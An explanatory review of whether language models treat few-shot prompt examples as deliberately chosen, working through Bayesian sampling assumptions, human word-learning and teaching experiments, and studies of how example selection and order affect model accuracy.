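# Do language models treat the examples in a prompt as deliberately chosen?

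## What would it mean to treat examples as chosen?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and predicts how the text continues. People set such a model a task by writing an instruction, or by writing out a few finished cases and leaving the last one open:

```
strawberry → yes
cherry → yes
raspberry → yes
banana →
```

Each finished line is a demonstration, a worked example that pairs an input with an output or label. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, between ten and a hundred demonstrations of a task (English sentences with their French translations, for instance) and then one more input to complete. They called this the few-shot setting. They used the term in-context learning for how the model adapts to a task from text in its prompt while its weights,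 the numbers that training fixed, stay the same. Across 42 benchmarks, performance with a few demonstrations rose faster with model size than performance with none. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one that it met in training. Some later work uses the term much more broadly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) applies it to any sequence task in which the context noticeably improves prediction. The narrower sense, learning from demonstrations, is the relevant one here.

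In the fruit prompt, the banana could reasonably get a yes, if the rule is "fruit", or a no, if the rule is "red fruit". All three demonstrations fit both rules, so they don't logically determine the answer. But a person reading the list may well wonder why all three fruits are red, which is a question about how the list was made and not only about what it contains.

### Three claims about a model and its examples

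To say that a model "learned from the examples" can mean three rather different things.

In the least demanding sense, a model treats examples as chosen if its output depends on them. If the yeses were changed to noes, or the fruits to tools, it might write something else after "banana". But a model's output can depend entirely on the examples without reflecting any assumption about where they came from. For instance, a model that simply repeats the most common label in the prompt will write "yes" here and would write "no" if the labels were noes.

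A stronger claim is that the model treats the examples as drawn from the concept, meaning the rule, category or task they illustrate. Someone who picks three fruits blindly from a mixed bowl will rarely get three red ones, but is certain to if the bowl holds only red fruit. If a prompt labels three red fruits "yes" and the next item is a banana, a model that accounts for this difference in probability leans towards "no", even though no example is labelled "no".

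A still stronger claim is that the model assumes the examples were picked by someone trying to help, and so treats the examples that person left out as evidence too. A helpful person who meant "fruit" would have noticed that three red fruits could mislead, and would have swapped one of them for a lime. The fact that all three are red therefore counts against "fruit" more than it would if the examples had been picked at random.

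Evidence that a model's behaviour depends on the examples does not settle either stronger claim. A model might also treat examples as drawn from the concept without its behaviour reflecting anyone's purpose.

### What selection does to Bayes' rule

Cognitive scientists have precise terms for these differences. The terms come from the study of human learners, but they describe only which conclusions follow from which assumptions, so they also apply to language models.

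Start with a set of candidate concepts, or hypotheses. Before seeing any examples, the learner gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. After seeing data $d$, Bayes' rule gives the updated, or posterior, probability:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The prior is what the learner believed before seeing the examples. The likelihood, $P(d \mid h)$, is the probability of getting these particular examples if $h$ is the true concept, and specifying it requires stating how the examples were selected. What the learner assumes about that selection is its sampling assumption. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, object that most models of learning ignore how the data were selected and implicitly treat them as a fairly uninformative random sample.

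Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the concept and then labels them correctly. Shafto and colleagues imagine a speaker who has "cat" in mind, picks a random object in the room, which happens to be a desk, and says that it is not a cat. If the room holds $N$ objects, each has a $1/N$ chance of being picked, whatever the concept. The likelihood is therefore $1/N$ for every hypothesis that agrees with the label and zero for the others. The constant $1/N$ cancels out of Bayes' rule, so an example can eliminate hypotheses but doesn't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

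This holds even when every label is positive, because the learner sees the items as well as the labels. Every surviving hypothesis predicts exactly those labels for those items, and the items were equally likely to turn up under all of them. If the learner saw only the labels, three positives would favour a broad concept, since broad concepts produce more positive labels than narrow ones.

Under strong sampling, the items come at random from within the concept. If the concept has $|h|$ members, each has a chance of $1/|h|$, and $n$ independent draws give

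$$P(d \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

for any hypothesis that contains all the examples, and zero otherwise. Now size matters. A small concept spreads its probability over few members, so it gave the observed examples a better chance than a large concept did. This is the size principle: among the concepts that fit, smaller ones gain support over larger ones, and the advantage multiplies with each further example.

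### Three numbers

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, use an example from earlier work on human concept learning. A computer program prints whole numbers up to 100 according to an unknown rule. It prints 2, 16 and 4. Will it also print 12?

Take two hypotheses. There are 7 powers of two up to 100 (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. Under strong sampling the likelihoods are $1/7^3$ and $1/50^3$, so the data favour powers of two by

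$$\left(\frac{50}{7}\right)^{3} = \frac{125{,}000}{343} \approx 364 \text{ to } 1.$$

The factor was only about 7 after the first number and about 51 after the second. If a fourth number were also a power of two, the factor would pass 2,600. Under weak sampling, both hypotheses have the same likelihood however many numbers appear, so the factor stays at 1.

A set like this is a suspicious coincidence because it fits a narrow concept and would be unlikely if a broader one were true. Six of the 50 even numbers up to 100 are powers of two, so three random draws from those even numbers would all be powers of two about once in 579 tries.

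To get from beliefs about concepts to an answer about 12, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain the new item $y$:

$$P(y \in C \mid d) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid d)$$

Here $C$ is the true concept. Suppose the two hypotheses are the only ones and were equally likely beforehand. Since 12 is even and not a power of two, the probability that it belongs to $C$ equals the probability of "even numbers", which is about 0.3 per cent under strong sampling and 50 per cent under weak sampling. The number 8 belongs to both concepts, so its probability is 1 under both assumptions. An experimenter who wants to detect a sampling assumption therefore has to ask about items like 12, on which the hypotheses that fit the examples disagree.

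Without other constraints, the size principle can favour contrived rules. "Start at 2 and keep squaring" has only three members, 2, 4 and 16, because the next value, 256, is out of range. Strong sampling therefore favours it over powers of two by $(7/3)^3$, nearly 13 to 1. Most people would still say powers of two, presumably because the squaring rule never occurs to them or seems contrived. The formalism accounts for this through the prior and the list of hypotheses. A learner that fails to draw the narrow conclusion may therefore be assuming weak sampling, or it may be assuming strong sampling over a different list of concepts.

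### A teacher and a learner

Strong sampling draws examples at random from the concept, with every member equally likely, whereas a teacher chooses examples to convey the concept. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two sets of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce either set, but the second teaches the concept much better, because a learner who saw only 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2. A good teacher looks for examples that are not only true but also rule out rival concepts.

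Pedagogical sampling is the name for this third case, in which someone picks the items so that the learner will arrive at the right concept. Shafto and colleagues describe it with a pair of equations. The teacher favours examples in so far as they would lead the learner to the intended concept:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The learner knows that the teacher picks in this way, and uses the teacher's probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

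$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to". Dividing by the total over all the examples the teacher could give turns the first equation into probabilities, and dividing by the total over all hypotheses does the same for the second. A learner who follows the second equation is a pedagogical learner. The power $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favors examples that produce more belief in the right concept. At 0, the teacher picks evenly among all the examples that fit the concept, which is the same as random selection. At 1, the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief in the right concept that it would produce. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the teacher's choices narrow to the examples that would produce the most belief. Shafto and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1 throughout.

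The definition is circular because the teacher's choice depends on the learner's inference, which depends on the teacher's choice. One way to resolve this is to start with a simple learner who assumes the examples are random. We then work out what a teacher would show that learner, what a learner who expected such a teacher would conclude, and so on until the numbers stop changing. The starting point matters because the equations generally have many solutions. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when the teacher can also show negative examples, and from strong sampling when only positive ones are available.

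Shafto and colleagues work through a toy case with six possible segments on a line and twelve possible pairs of labelled points. Each segment fits three of the pairs, so a teacher choosing among those at random would show each a third of the time. For one of the segments, one pair fits no other segment, and the other two pairs each fit one other segment. A learner who assumed the pairs were random would therefore give the right segment a probability of 1 after seeing the unambiguous pair and 1/2 after seeing either of the others. A teacher who picks pairs in proportion to these probabilities shows the unambiguous pair half of the time instead of a third. Shafto and colleagues then repeat this process until the result is stable. They reason that a learner who knows the teacher is helpful will draw different conclusions, and that the teacher should allow for that too.

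The rational speech act model describes how listeners read more into an utterance than its literal meaning. Its equations, given in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), have the same form as those of the teaching model, with a speaker in place of the teacher and an utterance in place of the example.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes that models of this kind describe settings in which the teacher's only aim is to be helpful and informative. They also assume that the teacher has a fair idea of which concepts the learner is considering. Someone writing a prompt may not meet either assumption. Prompt examples are also chosen in different ways, so no single assumption is right for every prompt. A person who types three examples by hand usually means them to be informative, though perhaps without much thought, whereas a script that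 pulls ten labelled rows at random from a dataset is doing something close to weak sampling.

### One Dalmatian

A small case shows how differently a learner can interpret the same evidence under the three assumptions. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) begins with a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian runs by. The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, mammals, spotted things or many other things. Suppose the only possible meanings are "Dalmatian" and "dog", each with a prior probability of 1/2. A teacher of "dog" can show only a Dalmatian or a poodle, and a teacher of "Dalmatian" can show only the Dalmatian. The learner sees the Dalmatian and hears that the word applies to it.

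With weak sampling, the Dalmatian came up by a process that ignored the word's meaning. Its chance was the same $1/N$ under both meanings, so

$$P(\text{“Dalmatian”} \mid \text{Dalmatian}) = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac12}{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac12 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac12} = \frac12.$$

The learner now knows that the word covers Dalmatians, and is no wiser about poodles.

With strong sampling, the Dalmatian was certain to appear if the word means "Dalmatian" and had an even chance if it means "dog":

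$$P(\text{“Dalmatian”} \mid \text{Dalmatian}) = \frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac12} = \frac23.$$

For the pedagogical learner, first take the position of a teacher who means "dog", sets the power at 1, and addresses a learner who assumes strong sampling. If this teacher shows the Dalmatian, that learner will believe in "dog" with probability 1/3, as the last calculation implies. If the teacher shows the poodle, the learner will believe in "dog" with probability 1, because a poodle rules out the narrow meaning. The teacher picks in proportion to these two numbers, so the chance of showing the Dalmatian is

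$$\frac{\frac13}{\frac13 + 1} = \frac14,$$

and the chance of showing the poodle is 3/4. A teacher who means "Dalmatian" has no choice and shows the Dalmatian with probability 1. The pedagogical learner puts these chances into Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{“Dalmatian”} \mid \text{Dalmatian}) = \frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12 + \frac14\cdot\frac12} = \frac45.$$

The narrow meaning becomes more likely because a helpful teacher who meant "dog" would probably have chosen the poodle. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) gives an everyday version of this reasoning: nobody who wanted to teach "dog" would show only pictures of Dalmatians.

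The 4/5 depends on the details. It drops to 3/4 if the teacher addresses a learner who assumes weak sampling. It rises to 10/11 if the power is 2, and falls to the 2/3 of strong sampling if the power is 0. It also assumes a single round of reasoning. A second round gives 6/7, a third gives 8/9, and further rounds approach 1. At the stable solution, a teacher of "dog" never shows the Dalmatian, so a learner who sees one Dalmatian can be certain the word means "Dalmatian". It is not obvious that any real learner reasons this far. Milli and colleagues trained neural networks to teach one another and found that one round was enough for the teaching network to arrive at strategies that people could recognise as sensible.

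### How to recognise a sampling assumption

A single narrow conclusion is little evidence of what a learner assumes about how examples are chosen. Suppose a learner sees one Dalmatian and then believes in the narrow meaning with probability 4/5. This may be a pedagogical learner, but a learner who assumes strong sampling and gave the narrow meaning a prior of 2/3 also ends at 4/5. So does a learner who assumes weak sampling and started at 4/5. Counting the examples does not easily settle the question either, because three Dalmatians bring a strong-sampling learner with even priors to 8/9, which is higher than the pedagogical learner reaches after one.

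A test for a sampling assumption keeps the examples the same and changes only the learner's beliefs about how they were selected. If generalisation then changes in the direction that the likelihoods predict, the learner is making a sampling assumption. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* illustrates this with a table of objects on which a teacher picks out three blue circles and calls them "wugs". In a second version, the teacher picks one blue circle, and a child who does not know the word picks the other two, which the teacher confirms are wugs. The data are the same three blue circles with the same labels. Suppose that half of the circles on the table are blue, and that "blue circle" and "circle" are equally likely meanings at first. When the teacher picks all three, strong sampling favours "blue circle" by $2^3$, or 8 to 1, which gives it a probability of 8/9. When the child picks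 two of them, only the teacher's own pick favours "blue circle", by 2 to 1, which gives it a probability of 2/3. Experiments on people have found a difference in the predicted direction.

The same design works on a prompt. The strawberry, the cherry and the raspberry stay the same in both versions, but the sentence before them changes. In one version it says that someone took items from a shopping list without looking and then labelled them, and in the other that someone picked them to convey the rule. A model that takes selection into account should be more willing to reject the banana in the second version. Because any added sentence can change what a model writes, the difference should appear only on items that separate the narrow rule from the broad one. Finding no difference would not necessarily show that the model ignores selection, since it might always assume strong sampling, whatever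 the prompt says about the source of its examples. Its conclusions would then grow narrower as more examples happen to fit the narrow rule, but would stay the same when the story changed.

It is harder to distinguish helpful selection from random draws within the concept (strong sampling). Both assumptions favour the narrow meaning in the Dalmatian example and differ only in how strongly they favour it. A clearer test compares sets of examples that strong sampling treats as equal, such as 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. Another compares a story in which someone draws members of the concept blindly with one in which the same person picks them to make a point.

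"Treating examples as chosen" here describes behaviour: the learner's conclusions vary with the selection process as one of the likelihoods implies. The learner need not consciously reason about a teacher. Shafto and colleagues make this point even about people. Their equations describe the outcome of teacher and learner reasoning about each other, and a psychological process without explicit recursion could produce the same outcome.

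## How do people respond when they know who picked the examples?

The wug example, in which either the teacher or the learner picks the last two objects, is based on an experiment in Xu and Tenenbaum's *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning* (2007). Both groups ended up with three labelled objects of one narrow kind, then judged whether the word also covered other members of the broader category.

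Both the 14 adults and the 24 children extended the word less widely when the teacher had picked all three examples. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, put the effect at a Cohen's *d* of 1.49 for the adults and 1.21 for the children. Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. These effects were therefore very large, but they were also very uncertain because there were so few participants. Lewis and Frank then ran the experiment five more times.

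| Experiment | Setting | People analysed | *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | In person | 14 | 1.49 (0.01 to 2.97) |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | In person | 24 | 1.21 (0.19 to 2.23) |
| Lewis and Frank 1 | Online, teacher present only in the wording | 195 | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.51) |
| Lewis and Frank 2 | Online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 (−0.22 to 0.88) |
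| Lewis and Frank 3 | In person | 31 | 0.45 (−0.38 to 1.28) |
| Lewis and Frank 4 | As 2, with more uniform objects | 140 | 0.59 (0.15 to 1.03) |
| Lewis and Frank 5 | Repeat of 4, sample size fixed in advance | 347 | 0.71 (0.43 to 0.99) |

All seven results are in the same direction, and their combined effect is 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults. Lewis and Frank warn against concluding from their data that the picture of the teacher and the more uniform objects strengthened the effect.

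They also excluded 30 to 40 per cent of their online participants. Some had answered inconsistently, and some learners had picked objects outside the narrow kind, so they saw different evidence from everyone else. Dropping those learners probably made the predicted result less likely, since people who try a wider range of objects presumably have a wider meaning in mind.

The effect therefore looks real and moderate in size. It shows that people do not treat all labelled examples as if they came from weak sampling. They need not think the teacher is trying to help, though, because a teacher who picked wugs at random would also give them reason to prefer the narrow meaning.

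### When more evidence supports less

Selection also matters when people generalise a property from one kind of animal to another. Suppose you learn that brown bears have a certain enzyme, and then that polar bears have it too. If someone chose these facts to show you which animals have the enzyme, two bears in a row suggest that only bears have it. The second fact can then make you less confident that lions have the enzyme, even though it adds another animal that does.

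The size principle leads to the same answer. Suppose the enzyme occurs either in the 8 species of bear or in a wider group of 40 species that includes lions, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Under strong sampling, the probability that lions have the enzyme is 1/6 after one bear example and 1/26 after two. Under weak sampling, it stays at 1/2.

Psychologists call this premise non-monotonicity, meaning that adding a premise to an argument weakens its conclusion. Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Leaping to Conclusions*, told people that the facts were chosen either to be helpful or at random. What people were told changed how far they generalised the property, and adding similar premises could weaken a conclusion, which a simple count of supporting cases would not predict. However, if "at random" means without regard to the property, the study compares weak sampling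 with helpful selection. It then has the same limitation as the wug experiment, because strong sampling would also make the extra bear count against lions.

Children also respond to what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a new toy with several functions. Children who saw a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one function explored the toy less afterwards, and found fewer of its other functions, than children who saw an adult trigger the same function by accident. The children seem to have reasoned that a teacher who knew of other functions would have shown those too.

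Bonawitz and colleagues assume that one could try a large number $M$ of things on the toy, and that an unknown number $n$ of them do something. Suppose a demonstrator makes the toy squeak. Someone who knows nothing about the toy and tries one thing at random has a $1/M$ chance of producing the squeak whatever $n$ is, so the squeak is no evidence about $n$. Someone who picks at random among the working functions has a $1/n$ chance of picking the squeak, so the squeak favours a toy with one function over a toy with four by 4 to 1. A teacher who wanted to convey all four functions would be even less likely to demonstrate only the squeak.

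The children's behaviour fits a learner who assumes that the adult chose the demonstration in order to teach, but it also fits one who assumes only that the adult picked from the functions that work. Or some children may simply have taken the demonstration as a hint about what they were supposed to do with the toy.

### Isolating the teacher's purpose

Shafto and colleagues ran three experiments on their model of teaching. Two include a case where learners should reach different conclusions depending on whether a helpful teacher picked the examples or they were drawn at random from the concept.

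Seventy-three undergraduates played the rectangle game, in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and clicks on points to help a learner work out where it is. The computer marks each point as inside or outside. The 18 people who taught clearly chose their points deliberately rather than at random. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of their inside points were in the corners of the rectangle, compared with the 50 per cent that an even scatter would give. Of their outside points, 97 per cent were in the nearest of three bands around the edge.

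The learners' responses in the game are less informative. Learners who were told that a teacher had picked two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, whereas learners who chose their own points and asked whether they were inside did not. But strong sampling also favours a small rectangle that just contains both points, as Shafto and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups had also seen different points, so they differed in their evidence as well as in who chose it.

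The second experiment fixes both problems. The concept was a "widget", and the 27 widgets were cards that each showed a line 8 to 22 millimetres long. Twenty-eight people each chose three cards to teach someone else how long the lines tend to be. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, a mix that a random draw would produce a little under one time in five.

Another 84 people then saw three widgets and rated how likely lines of other lengths were to be widgets too. Some saw sets that the teachers had chosen, and others saw random sets. Whichever set they saw, some read that an earlier participant had selected the cards specifically to teach, and others read that the cards were a random sample. Some people therefore saw teachers' cards described as random, and others the reverse.

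People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards generalised to a narrower range of lengths. If the story had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. This makes sense if a teacher uses the shortest and longest cards to mark the limits of the category, because little should then lie beyond them. Three random cards will often miss the extremes, so the category probably extends beyond them. However, sets that teachers had actually chosen led to wider generalisation, because they covered a wider range of lengths.

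Strong sampling can't explain the effect of the story. In both stories, the cards come from within the category, so a learner who assumes strong sampling has no reason to answer differently from one story to the other. The manipulation is only a short paragraph of text, so it is easy to adapt to a prompt.

Still, the ratings might have been narrower simply because the mention of a teacher made people stricter, since the story's effect did not detectably differ between people who saw teachers' cards and people who saw random ones. A teacher may also change what people expect to learn, as well as how they interpret the examples. Shafto and colleagues discuss an experiment with ten-month-old infants in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in full view, hid it under another. Infants often keep searching under the first container, but they did so less when the adult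 left out the usual eye contact and calling of the child's name. One explanation is that these signals lead infants to expect a general lesson, such as that toys belong under the first container. In Bayesian terms, that would be a change in the prior rather than in the likelihood.

The third experiment is harder to explain as strictness, because the pedagogical answer is a different concept rather than a narrower one. Eighty-six undergraduates learned how three variables, A, B and C, affect one another. In a chain, A turns on B and B turns on C. In a common-cause structure, A turns on both B and C directly. Suppose someone switches on A twice, and all three variables come on both times. Either structure would produce this. But a teacher trying to show the chain would have done better to switch on A once and then B, because B would turn on C and leave A off. The choice to repeat A therefore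 suggests a common cause. Strong sampling doesn't support this inference, because it treats the choice of what to switch on as random.

Learners who believed a teacher had chosen what to switch on favoured the common cause more than learners who believed someone was just trying to work out the connections. The difference was clear for people who had played the teacher beforehand ($p < 0.01$) and borderline for those who had not ($p = 0.054$). In a second set of problems, where an effect unexpectedly failed or appeared, only the people who had taught first showed the predicted pattern. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these people remembered which choices suit which structure and didn't have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch.

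This is the best evidence from the three experiments that people reason about a teacher's purpose. It also shows that they don't do so very reliably, at least when they have only played the learner. Many undergraduates did not match the equations exactly, so it would be unfair to expect a language model to.

### How firm is the human benchmark?

In the paper that opens with the Dalmatian, Xu and Tenenbaum found that people who saw three Dalmatians called by a new word were less willing to apply it to other dogs than people who saw one. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that this "suspicious-coincidence effect" comes from memory and attention, because people who see three similar objects side by side compare them, notice what they share and remember it. When they showed the objects one at a time, the effect disappeared and even tended to reverse.

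Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the disagreement to the order of the trials rather than the timing of the examples. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, varying the timing and three other details on which the earlier studies differed. When the trials with one example came first, the effect was large in all six experiments (*d* from 1.10 to 1.43). When the trials with three examples came first, it was absent or slightly reversed (*d* from −0.43 to 0.02).

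Their explanation is that people carry examples over from one trial to the next. Someone who has already seen three green peppers may treat the single pepper in a later trial as a fourth, and so generalise narrowly from it too. Oddly, it made no difference whether the later pepper came with a new word. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a language model by starting a new prompt for each trial, but putting several trials in one prompt could well recreate it.

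None of these 12 experiments varied who picked the examples. The large effect comes from comparing one example with three, which is relevant to the size principle. The best estimate for the contrast between teacher and learner is still 0.53, which is much smaller.

Even the size principle doesn't fit everyone. The Bayesian account predicts that children who know more about a category will draw narrower conclusions from several similar examples, but Jenkins et al. (2015) found that these children generalised more broadly than adults and less knowledgeable children. People also seem to vary a good deal in how strongly they make any sampling assumption, so an average across participants may not describe many of them.

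Another worry is that people might be responding to how things look rather than reasoning about selection. Vera (2026) checked this in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* by reanalyzing the data from the 12 experiments, which covered 520 people, some of whom took part more than once. Vera used eight trained image-recognition networks to measure how far each test picture was from the average of the examples a person had just seen.

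Visual similarity accounts for part of the pattern. Within the category being taught, people were less likely to extend a word to pictures that were further from the examples. This held when any of the eight networks was used to measure distance, and also with an untrained network, but not when raw pixels were compared. The evidence was weaker when Vera let the strength of the relationship vary from picture to picture, with only five of the eight networks still giving a clear association. It remained unclear whether trial order changed the influence of similarity.

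Similarity did not explain the effect of the mix of examples. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to only 1.1 per cent of the more distant members of the domain, such as other animals. After three varied examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5 per cent. Yet the average visual distance between those pictures and the examples was almost the same in both cases, at 0.892 and 0.845 on one network's scale. Vera did not test measures that account for how spread out the examples are, which might do better.

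Three different animals rule out "Dalmatian" and "dog" as meanings of the word however they were selected, so even a learner who assumes weak sampling would extend the word much further after seeing them. That jump is therefore not evidence of a sampling assumption either.

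## Does it matter to a model which examples it is shown?

In the widget experiment, Shafto and colleagues varied the cards that people saw and, separately, what they were told about who had chosen them. Most research on language models varies only the examples and measures whether the answers get better or worse. They often change a lot, so there is little doubt about the first of the three claims, that a model's output depends on its examples. But most of these effects can be explained without supposing the model assumes anything about how the examples were selected.

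### Similarity, order and the last label

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared randomly chosen examples with ones that resembled the query. A separate program converted each sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then picked the training examples whose numbers were closest to the query's. On a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 28.6 per cent with random examples and 41.6 per cent with similar ones. A similar question may contain a related fact or show what form the answer should take, and a model can use either without inferring how the example was chosen.

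In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) kept the examples fixed and changed only their order. Four examples can be arranged in 24 ways. With GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes, some arrangements gave close to the best accuracy then known, while others were little better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another.

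Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already found part of the reason in *Calibrate Before Use*. Reordering one set of four film-review examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt and labels that appeared near its end. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one came last, it labelled nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with meaningless text such as "N/A", measured the model's bias towards each label, and adjusted its probabilities to remove that bias. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

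The preference for frequent labels could be reasonable if the examples are a random sample of reviews, because three positives out of four are then evidence that positive reviews are common. The preference for the last label is harder to justify, because the order of a random sample carries no information. Neither preference shows that the model treats the examples as deliberately chosen.

### Do these effects fade?

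More recent studies have found smaller benefits from choosing examples similar to the query, though they used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on five text-classification tasks, with one example per label. Compared with no examples, random ones raised average accuracy by 6.9 points for Llama and 8.0 for Qwen. Choosing examples that shared words with the query added only another 1.5 and 2.7 points. Three methods that use trained selectors did no better on average than this word matching, and for Llama two of them did worse than random choice.

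The results behind these averages vary a lot between questions. Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets of examples on each test question. Depending on the task and the model, the model got 44 to 94 per cent of the questions right with almost any set, and 4 to 41 per cent wrong with almost any set. The choice of examples mattered most for the rest, which made up 28 per cent of the test questions when Llama sorted questions by type, but less than 1 per cent when it judged the sentiment of film reviews.

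A badly chosen example can be worse than none. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) used each of 1,119 science questions in turn as the only example for a model with three billion parameters. Accuracy on the test questions varied widely, and some examples made the model less accurate than it was with none. Osman and colleagues had hoped to predict the good examples from simple measures of the model's internal activity, but none tracked performance closely.

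With very many examples, the exact selection may matter less. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) had two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, translate to and from Javanese and Sundanese, with up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words) of examples in the prompt. They first used the opening rows of each dataset, then repeated the experiment with random rows. Translation quality did not differ significantly ($t = 1.03$, $p = 0.31$).

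This result is easy to overinterpret. Unless someone had sorted the dataset, its opening rows were also an arbitrary selection, so neither version used examples picked to be informative. The kind of text in the prompt did matter, with pairs of translated sentences helping most and ordinary web text in the target language helping least. Adding more examples stopped helping after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and quality fell as the prompt approached the models' context limit.

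### Correct examples that mislead

A correct example doesn't always help a model, as Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They gave models 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative, some of which they had edited to reverse the meaning. For instance, a sentence that called a film wonderful might be changed to begin with "I can't say". They updated the labels to match, so every example was still correct, and they stated in the prompt that the task was sentiment analysis.

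Editing all 32 examples lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences from 96.4 to 56.9 per cent, and the newer Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2 to 66.0 per cent. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, lowered accuracy only mildly, so the larger drops were not simply a failure to follow the task.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edits make reversal look like part of the rule. "Judge the sentiment" fits the edited examples, but so does something like "find the word of praise or blame and give the opposite label". The two rules give opposite labels for an ordinary sentence. If this explanation is right, the examples do harm because they fit a wrong rule as well as the right one, regardless of why anyone chose them.

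The edited sentences barely affected the largest models in two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. The pattern was similar on logic problems, where Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the examples and shuffled the premises. On the hard problems, these changes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8 to 51.9 per cent, but Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1 to 86.6. Gemma-4-31B did slightly better on these problems with no examples (87.3 per cent) than with eight clean ones (85.9).

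Position still mattered in the smaller models, but not always in the same direction. When 28 of the 32 sentiment examples were edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1 per cent with the edited examples last and 70.1 with them first. Two newer small models did worse with the edited examples first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.2 per cent with them first and 92.8 with them last, and Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent examples, but their results for the two newer models suggest greater sensitivity to earlier ones.

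Earlier examples can interfere with later ones even when the inputs are random. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the outputs of linear and quadratic functions from examples, then gave the networks prompts that switched from a linear function to a quadratic one. Errors on the quadratic function grew with the number of linear examples before it and shrank with further quadratic examples. Each training sequence had come from a single function, so it made some sense for earlier examples to influence later predictions. That influence reflects an expectation that the function will stay the same, not one about how anyone picked the inputs. Rød and colleagues caution that their results don't directly measure how large language models behave.

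Newer and larger models therefore seem less affected by awkward examples, but no model can recover information that the examples don't contain.

### Examples that settle the rule

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) compared examples that point to one rule with examples that fit several. In one task, the model saw countries paired with sports and had to name the sport for a new country. The "identifying" examples used distinctive national or traditional sports. The "ambiguous" examples used sports that were connected with the country but could have been paired with it for several reasons. A second task paired companies with people, such as their founders. The test questions were the same for both kinds of example.

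The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3 models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 235 billion, in per cent.

| Task and model | Ambiguous, 2 examples | Ambiguous, 8 examples | Identifying, 2 examples | Identifying, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 55.9 |
| Sports, 235B | 26.5 | 20.2 | 42.1 | 60.2 |
| People, 30B | 73.5 | 82.0 | 90.8 | 99.0 |
| People, 235B | 71.3 | 64.8 | 94.0 | 84.5 |

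Identifying examples were better in every comparison. On the sports task, their advantage with eight examples was about 40 points for both models, so the larger model did not make up for the ambiguity. The larger model also did no better with eight ambiguous examples than with two. Tong and colleagues report that the advantage generally grows with the number of examples, but it did so only on the sports task. On the people task, it stayed level for the smaller model and shrank a little for the larger one.

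The experiment drew each kind of example from a pool of only ten pairs, and the pools differed in more than ambiguity. A list of distinctive national sports shows the model what sort of answer to give, which may help even if the model never compares rival rules.

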